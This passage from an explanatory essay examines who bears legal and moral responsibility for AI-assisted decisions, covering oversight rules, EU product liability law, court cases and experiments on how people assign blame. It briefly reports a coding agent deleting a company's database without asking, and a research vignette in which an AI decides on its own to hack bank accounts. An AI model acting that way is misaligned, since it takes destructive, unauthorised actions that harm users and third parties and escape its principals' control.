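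In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies then do harm by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty systems and by letting vendors and agencies shift responsibility onto front-line workers. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting the system. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, makes a similar criticism of Article 14, arguing that it relies on oversight without evidence that this reduces risk.

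Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 26 requires the reviewer to have competence, training, authority and support, so a signature alone is not enough. The strength of this reply depends on why the review fails.

The EU AI Act's oversight requirement is strongest where workers lack power. If the bank staff whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had been assigned to oversee a loan system in the EU, the bank would have been in breach, because they had no effective way to correct a result. The requirement is weaker for the recruiting director in the same study, who had the authority to reject a recommendation but felt that only a rejection needed defending. The employer could satisfy the wording of Article 26 without removing that pressure. Article 14 requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this would not remove the pressure either, since the director already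 knew what was happening.

The radiologist has competence and authority but too little time. "Necessary support" could reasonably include time, but Article 26 does not define the phrase, and another of its paragraphs preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital could therefore argue that it may decide how long the radiologist's queue is. The amended Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, and these could settle the question by treating a workable caseload as part of support.

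Green's demand for evidence would be a useful addition. Before relying on its radiologists to catch the software's mistakes, the hospital could test them by mixing old scans into an ordinary night's queue, with safeguards to keep the scans out of patients' records. Each scan would show a known bleed that the software had missed. If the radiologists also missed most of these bleeds, the hospital would know that its oversight was failing, however well qualified the radiologists were.

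### The rules against the five tests

All these rules assign duties before any harm occurs, so they pass the first test of a clear assignment. They all fail the fourth because none determines who deserves recognition for a good outcome. The table compares them on the other three tests.

| Rule | Who has to answer | Does this match their control? | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Provider and deployer | Largely, though the Act does not mention the overseer's time | National authorities, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
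| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation that makes the decision, including a scoring agency | Yes, since SCHUFA | Data protection authorities and courts |
| California SB 1120 | The insurer, which must use a qualified clinician | Partly, because the law sets no minimum time for a review | State regulators |
| UK senior managers regime | A named senior manager, as well as the firm | Yes, because the manager must only take reasonable steps | Financial regulators |
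| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders, operators and the officials who approve the weapon | It depends on what counts as "appropriate" judgment | The department itself |
| Medical codes | The individual doctor | Not always, since a doctor may have no say over staffing or software | Professional regulators |

The British regime does best on these three tests because it names a person with the power to change how the work is done. It depends on regulators willing to investigate, and a firm can weaken it by drafting the statements of responsibility so narrowly that neither of two managers is responsible for a problem. A hospital could adopt the same approach without a new law. The manager who draws up the night rota would sign a statement covering staffing, the software's settings and the decision to suspend it. After a missed bleed, the tribunal could ask what reasonable steps the manager had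 taken, as well as what the radiologist had seen.

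## Who pays when the decision causes harm

A fine on the hospital manager would go to the state, not to the man with the missed bleed. He needs compensation to pay for his care, and he has three main ways to claim it. He can argue that someone was negligent, that the hospital must pay for its employee's negligence, or that the company sold a defective product.

### Three kinds of claim for one missed bleed

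A person is negligent if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor in English law has taken reasonable care if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a court can reject such an opinion if it has no logical basis. The radiologist's lawyers would ask other radiologists to testify that a careful reader could have missed so small a bleed. They might also call witnesses to say that many colleagues rely on the software at night when it flags nothing. A court could believe those witnesses and still find the habit unreasonable if nobody had checked which bleeds the software misses.

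The man must also prove that the error caused his brain damage. English courts ask whether earlier treatment would more likely than not have prevented it. He receives full compensation if treatment that night had a 60 per cent chance of success, but nothing if it had a 40 per cent chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent, and the House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance.

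Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for negligence that an employee commits in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This gives the man a defendant with money, but he still has to prove that the radiologist was at fault. He could instead claim that the hospital itself was negligent because its rota left too little time for each scan, and the court would then examine the manager's decisions. If the hospital had sent its night scans to an outside firm, ordinary vicarious liability might not apply. But the UK Supreme Court held in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) that an institution sometimes remains liable for a contractor's negligence towards vulnerable people in its care, such as patients.

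Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. The injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. One bleed missed by the software doesn't prove a defect, since no software finds every bleed.

| Claim | What the man must prove | Who pays | Why it might fail |
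| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The radiologist's negligence | She fell below the accepted standard, and this caused his injury | The radiologist or her insurer | A careful reader might have missed the bleed too |
| Vicarious liability | The same, and that she was working as the hospital's employee | The hospital | She works for an outside firm |
| The hospital's own negligence | It ran an unsafe night service, and this caused his injury | The hospital | More time might not have changed her reading |
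| Defective product | The software was less safe than the public can expect, and this caused his injury | The company | The software may have worked as well as anyone could expect |

Only the last claim can succeed if everyone took reasonable care. It would compensate the man even in what Matthias would call a responsibility gap.

Under American law, doctors bear most of the risk. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that practitioners are left "holding the bag". According to the journal's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), physicians are liable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, hospitals may share the liability, and software companies usually have little.

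### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to replace its product liability rules, which date from 1985 and were written for physical goods. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), counts software as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or the company's servers, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who contributed to OpenClaw would probably owe nothing under it.

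Several of its rules would help the man. If a product is meant to prevent damage, a court must consider whether it failed to do so. The preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm, and software that flags bleeds is similar. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so the company could not defend itself just by pointing to its instruction to "read every scan". The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what the company owes the man either, so the company could not use her as a moral crumple zone to avoid paying him. National law may still let the company recover part of the money from the hospital.

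The Directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. Once the man has shown that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form he can understand. The court must presume that the software was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble includes a failure to build in legally required logging.
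- The harm resulted from an obvious malfunction.

If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

However, a company has to disclose only evidence it still has. The man can sue within three years of learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable, but normally no later than ten years after the software went on sale. The AI Act normally allows the company to delete the log after six months, and if it has done so by the time he sues, the court cannot order the company to produce it.

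Under the development risk defence, the company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the preamble, under which a manufacturer stays liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Matthias's unpredictable lift might fall under either the defence or the preamble. Countries may also opt out of the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 member states, found that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it for most products, so the same undiscoverable defect could lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

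### Losses that the Directive excludes

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own, though people may be able to claim for these under other laws. It also excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals, not companies, are entitled to compensation under it.

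These exclusions matter for AI because many of the decisions people now share with it concern money or opportunities. A customer whose bank wrongly refuses her a loan has no claim under the Directive. Neither does PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned its customers in October 2026 that they would bear any losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. The Directive would not help them recover those losses from the agent's maker.

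### When the new rules begin

Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products that go on the market after 8 December, and the 1985 rules will continue to apply to older ones. But a substantial update counts as a new product, so if the company makes one to its old scan software after that date, the new rules will apply to the updated version.

Many countries will miss the deadline. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished incorporating the directive into national law, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed the Austrian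 and Bulgarian laws as drafts. Under EU law, a person normally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law incorporates it. An injured patient in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to rely on the old rules at first, although the Bulgarian draft would apply retroactively.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission had proposed a second law to help people who need to prove negligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and created a "presumption of causality" that defendants could rebut. Suppose the man proved that the company had neglected a legal duty to test its software, and that the missing flag led to his injury. If the neglect had probably affected the software's output, the court would have presumed that it caused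 the missing flag, and he would not have had to trace its effect through the software's internal weights. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, the proposal could also have helped with claims against a hospital or bank that used AI carelessly.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a Paris summit where the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Parliament's internal market committee had called the law premature and unnecessary. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that other lawmakers and some member states resisted the withdrawal, which became formal in October 2025.

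*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes how the dispute returned to the Parliament on 22 October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pointed out that if a phone charger explodes, the manufacturer has to pay. She also wanted the rules to cover the testing and development of AI. Earlier that month, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, had argued that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

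The centre-right opposed new rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Swedish member Arba Kokalari, who said that Socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet" and that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. She also argued that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant. He pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive, which already cover some aspects of liability.

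The Product Liability Directive already makes AI companies pay for physical injuries caused by defective products, so Van Sparrentak's charger is a weak example. Benifei's argument is better, because the AI Act gives victims no general right to damages and the Directive doesn't cover the financial losses that a faulty loan or hiring system is likely to cause. But the withdrawn proposal would have solved only part of this problem, because it would have made existing claims easier to prove without creating new ones. A rejected loan applicant would still have needed a national law that recognised her loss.

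### "The AI did it"

Some companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI systems do. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a passenger, Jake Moffatt, who asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The airline refused to pay and denied that it was liable for information from the chatbot.

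A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called this a remarkable submission. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also did not think Moffatt should have had to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

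On 28 May 2026, a Munich court reached a similar conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Two publishers complained that the summaries linked them to subscription scams. In *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, Connor (2026) reports that Google denied having adopted the content as its own. The court rejected this defence.

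German courts normally hold a search engine liable only if it fails to act after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) explains why a Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI summaries. The summaries presented information in Google's own words and structure. They also made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, the first of which did not mention the publishers who sued. If Google were not responsible for these claims, the publishers would have had no one to sue.

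Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the summary read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check it. The scan company could face a similar objection if it advertises that its software saves time but argues in court that a person should have fully checked the result. But its position is stronger than Google's, because a radiologist is a trained professional whose job includes checking scans.

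The Munich judgment is an interim order to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not award damages, and Google said it would appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to take up the question in an appeal from the Hamm case.

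Air Canada and Google each ran the system that made the false statement, but in *Mobley v. Workday*, the employers used a system that Workday supplied. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

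In July 2024, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates, and that it made no difference that software did this instead of a person. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a supplier could be liable alongside the employer when its product screens people out.

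Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil case by claiming that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The company in the missed-bleed case could therefore no longer argue that its software acted autonomously, but it could still blame the radiologist. The law does not specify how to divide liability among the people and companies involved.

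### Responsibility for self-driving vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of this responsibility before an accident happens. When a vehicle is driving itself with a government-authorised feature, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle speeds or runs a red light, the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take control but is not driving, generally commits no offence. The company can face fines and other penalties and may lose its authorisation. The user-in-charge keeps duties that do not depend on driving, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

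Under the British Act, a vehicle that needs its user to take over must issue a "transition demand", give the user enough time to prepare, and keep driving safely in the meantime. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out, but the vehicle must still deal safely with a user who does not respond, for example by stopping. A company therefore has to plan for a failed handover. Elish criticised the certification of aircraft autopilots because it always treated a failed handover as the pilot's failure.

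Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

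In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to divide responsibility after a crash. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it, the car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked vehicle. McGee testified that he had trusted the system to brake for an obstacle. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, and that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

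On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla owed only about $43 million of the compensation because, under Florida law, each party generally pays only in proportion to its own fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive would make the manufacturer of a defective car pay the victims in full, even if a careless driver was mostly to blame.

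The British Act would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road, so he would have counted as an ordinary driver. But the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised system in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. That addresses one issue in the trial, whether Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. The British approach assigns responsibility more clearly than a jury can, but only for systems that can operate safely without a person. The brain-scan software cannot, so a similar law would not protect the radiologist either.

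### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe medicine, a task that normally requires a doctor. In January 2026, the state began a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may issue them without prior review. A later pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward, and then only a weekly sample.

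The physician's control shrinks at each of these stages. When she has to approve each prescription, she can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. When she reviews prescriptions afterwards, she can only correct mistakes, and when she checks a sample, she never sees most of the prescriptions. A rule that kept her personally liable for all of them would make her a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for mistakes she had little power to prevent.

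The early checks also provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If an AI treats 500 patients without a serious error, its serious error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 500, or about 1 in 170, by a standard statistical rule. After 250 renewals without one, the limit is about 1 in 80. These figures assume that later patients resemble the early ones. Acne creams rarely do serious harm, so Utah can tolerate more uncertainty about them than it could about blood thinners.

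Doctronic told Politico that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI system itself, which would hold the system to the same level of responsibility as a human doctor. A patient harmed by a prescription could then be compensated even if no doctor saw it, though the amount would depend on the policy's limits and exclusions. A court would also have to decide how to apply a standard designed for human doctors, since a system might make fewer mistakes than a doctor overall but still make some that no doctor would.

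### The RISE Act

A bill in the US Congress would leave more of the risk with professionals. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about its model, tell professionals about the model's known limits and failures, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a new kind of failure. Developers who acted recklessly or committed fraud would lose the protection.

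The argument for the bill is that the professional knows the patient, chooses whether to use the tool, and already has a licence and a duty of care. The bill would also give the radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study some of what he asked for, because a developer that hid its software's weaknesses would lose its immunity.

But a professional who knows about a weakness cannot always compensate for it. Suppose the company discloses that its software misses one in five small bleeds, and the hospital still gives the radiologist two minutes for each scan. She has no extra time to look for the bleeds the software misses. If she and the hospital took reasonable care and still missed the bleed, the man would receive nothing under the bill, whereas the EU Directive would let him claim from the company if the software was defective. The bill would also give the developer less financial reason to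 fix a fault it had disclosed. A better version would protect the developer only from claims about errors that the professional had a realistic chance to catch.

### Making the cheapest preventer pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One general economic rule for doing this is to place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then saves money by preventing the harm whenever prevention costs less than paying for it.

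This can be illustrated with the invented figures used earlier to divide responsibility for the missed bleed. Suppose the hospital scans 100 people with bleeds each year, and each missed bleed causes €50,000 of harm on average. A more sensitive setting would cost the company €100,000 a year, and careful reading would cost the hospital €500,000 in extra staff.

| Precautions | Missed bleeds | Harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
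| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | €3,000,000 | €0 | €3,000,000 |
| Sensitive setting only | 20 | €1,000,000 | €100,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Careful reading only | 10 | €500,000 | €500,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Both | 5 | €250,000 | €600,000 | €850,000 |

The company can prevent harm most cheaply, avoiding 40 missed bleeds for €100,000. If it alone is liable, it will choose the sensitive setting. But the hospital then has no financial reason to pay for careful reading, and the total cost stays at €1,100,000 instead of falling to €850,000. The company could pay the hospital to read carefully, because spending €500,000 would save it €750,000 in damages. But with many hospitals as customers, it would struggle to check how long each radiologist looks at a scan.

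Negligence law can supply the missing incentive. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated a party as negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. On these figures, the hospital is negligent under that test even after the company has chosen the sensitive setting. Holding the company strictly liable and the hospital liable for negligence therefore works better here than making either of them pay for everything. A court would need figures like these to apply the test, but real hospitals and companies rarely have them.

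The rule also fails when the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply cannot pay full damages, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the company has only €1 million and no insurance, and the hospital reads quickly. With the standard setting, the company causes €3 million of harm and goes bankrupt. With the sensitive setting, it causes €1 million of harm and still loses everything. So it gains nothing by spending €100,000 on the sensitive setting, and with the standard setting its victims recover only a third of their losses.

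Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for cars, because the insurer can pay the victims and charge more for riskier settings. The Product Liability Directive does not require it, though it lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. Voluntary insurance may become harder to find. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

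Contracts can defeat the rule even when the company has plenty of money. The Directive prevents the company from limiting what it owes the injured man, but not from making the hospital promise to reimburse it. The man would still receive his compensation, but the hospital would be paying for harm caused by a setting that only the company can change, and the company would have little financial reason to change it.

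Some such contracts are harmless or even useful. Under the Directive, a larger manufacturer that uses a small firm's software in its product can agree not to recover damages from that firm. The manufacturer can usually afford to pay, and it can test the software before selling the product. A hospital that buys finished software has less opportunity to test it and cannot redesign it. Its purchasing committee could agree to reimburse the software company only for mistakes by hospital staff. A small clinic with no other supplier, however, may have to accept whatever terms the company offers.

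## How jurors and co-workers assign blame

If the man with the missed bleed sued in the United States and the case did not settle, a jury would usually decide whether the radiologist had been careless. Few cases involving medical AI have reached a jury, so researchers give members of the public a short written case, or vignette, and ask them to judge it. They change one detail at a time, such as whether the software flagged the scan, to measure how much that detail affects blame.

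### Disagreeing with the software

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and four colleagues published an experiment of this kind in the journal *NEJM AI*. They told 652 adults about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who had missed lung cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, using figures from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

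| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Blame for the missed bleed rose by about 17 percentage points if the AI had found it. If the AI had missed it too, blame did not differ significantly from that in the version with no AI. The missing flag alone would therefore probably help the radiologist in our case only a little, but it would help more if jurors learned how rarely an unflagged scan contains a bleed. Error rates made less difference in the cancer case.

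In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that giving them error rates corrects this. That is plausible, but the participants may have been too reassured by the figures. If half of the scans the software flags do show a bleed, a flag is a strong reason to look again. A 1 per cent error rate among unflagged scans doesn't indicate how visible this particular bleed was. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer could make both points.

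Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, which made the bleed worse and caused irreversible damage, according to AJMC (2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75 per cent of participants faulted the radiologist who read the scan once, and 53 per cent faulted the one who read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

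AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading looks like passive deference to the machine. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. Participants may have valued the independent first opinion, or they may have thought that two looks were more careful than one. A third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the flag visible both times, would distinguish between these two explanations.

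The 53 per cent is close to the 56 per cent who faulted a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that double reading removes the extra blame for contradicting the AI and reduces blame little further. The experiment also does not cover our case, in which the software missed the man's bleed.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

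Some physicians use AI to choose treatments, and its advice may depart from standard care. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following such advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with a vignette about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

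*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries. The study analysed answers collected in 2023 and 2024 from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table shows the average ratings, arranged by the dose the patient received.

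| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.

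In all the samples, participants thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. A physician who rejects standard advice gives an unusual dose, which goes against both usual practice and the AI's recommendation. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found that ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent. Their test was loose because it treated any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. It would dismiss even the 0.71-point gap between American ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice. Still, the gaps for unusual advice were only 0.13 points among American adults, 0.14 among German adults and 0.28 among German physicians, so these results give little support to the scholars' warning.

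In the American figures for 2023, a physician's rating was 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the patient received. In 2020, the difference was 1.22 points. People may have become less impressed by an AI's endorsement, but the drop could have another cause, because the two studies recruited through different companies and excluded many participants.

On average, the German physicians rated decisions 0.67 points higher than American adults did. A medical expert may therefore judge a physician who contradicts an AI more favorably than a jury would. However, all of these physicians worked at academic hospitals, and few may have had the experience of a court-appointed expert.

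### Sharing a task with an AI

Colleagues and managers also assign blame, usually long before any court does. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 1,801 people about teams that processed bank loans. Each team paired a human employee with a teammate, which was either an AI system or another person. An internal inquiry found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but did not establish which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that it belonged entirely to the employee rather than the teammate.

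People gave the employee 7 to 14 more points when the teammate was an AI, whether they were judging someone else or imagining themselves as the employee. In a comparison of serious and minor errors, the employee got about 65 points for either kind when working with an AI, and 51 to 54 when working with a colleague. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference.

In the first experiment, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 47.8 points of the blame and the AI slightly more than half, so these results do not show that people always blame themselves more than the machine. They did blame themselves more than participants with a human teammate, who gave themselves 40.8. The scale also did not let participants assign blame to the bank or the company that supplied the AI, so anyone who thought either was at fault had to express that through the AI's share.

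Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, because people see the AI as working within limits that others set and assume that the human was freer to question or override the result. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have described the human as more autonomous to justify their earlier answer. Neither a feeling of threatened self-worth nor beliefs about the AI's mental abilities explained the shift. The researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance.

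### When people blame the machine

Other experiments find the reverse. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described a user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. They rated the AI's role in causing the losses at 80 and the user's at 42.

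A second experiment varied who had chosen the crime. When the user told the AI to hack the bank, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47, even though the AI still carried out the theft. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, its blame was 73, about the same as when it chose only the method. In a third experiment, an AI told a person to hack the bank, and participants gave the person 87 and the AI 57. They therefore blamed a person who followed a criminal instruction far more than an AI that did the same.

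The two sets of findings are compatible because the vignettes contain different information. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had chosen the harmful act, and participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen it. The bank vignettes did not specify this, and people apparently assumed that the human had more freedom to choose. The experiments also differ in what they compare. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a human who works with an AI to a human who works with a colleague, while Carro and Lagnado compare the human directly with the AI, using a separate scale for each. A radiologist who signs the report resembles the human in the bank vignettes, because everyone knows that she could have written something else. Crane's case is closer to those in Carro and Lagnado's study, because his coding agent deleted PocketOS's database without asking him.

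Blame also depends on who else appears in the story. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly where the user had made only the innocent request. Participants held the developer strongly responsible for the harm, so they did not see a responsibility gap. In another experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame for the same innocent request then fell from 50 to 28. A company could therefore affect how much people blame its customers just by changing how it describes its product.

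### Different questions for people and machines

People may also use different reasoning for each party. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people 16 simulated car journeys in which a human and an AI took turns driving and arrived too late. The human knew about road closures and the AI knew about traffic. At one point the AI asked whether to switch drivers, and the human decided. The researchers predicted the human's responsibility with this formula:

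Responsibility = a + bE + cS + d(E × S)

E is how likely the human was to make the other choice, given what they knew. S is the chance that they would have arrived on time with that choice. The researchers estimated the weights a, b, c and d from the participants' answers. For the missed bleed, E would be how strongly the circumstances called for a second look, and S would be the chance that a second look would have found the bleed.

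The formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a simpler rule based on how long the human drove. For the AI, the simpler rule did better, at 0.96. On average, then, people judged the human by the available alternatives and the AI by how much it had done. But individual participants differed a lot. The simpler rule best predicted ratings of the human for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full formula for only three. Two jurors could agree on all the facts of the missed bleed and still blame the radiologist to different degrees, if one judges her by what another look would have revealed and the other by how much of the work she did.

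### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

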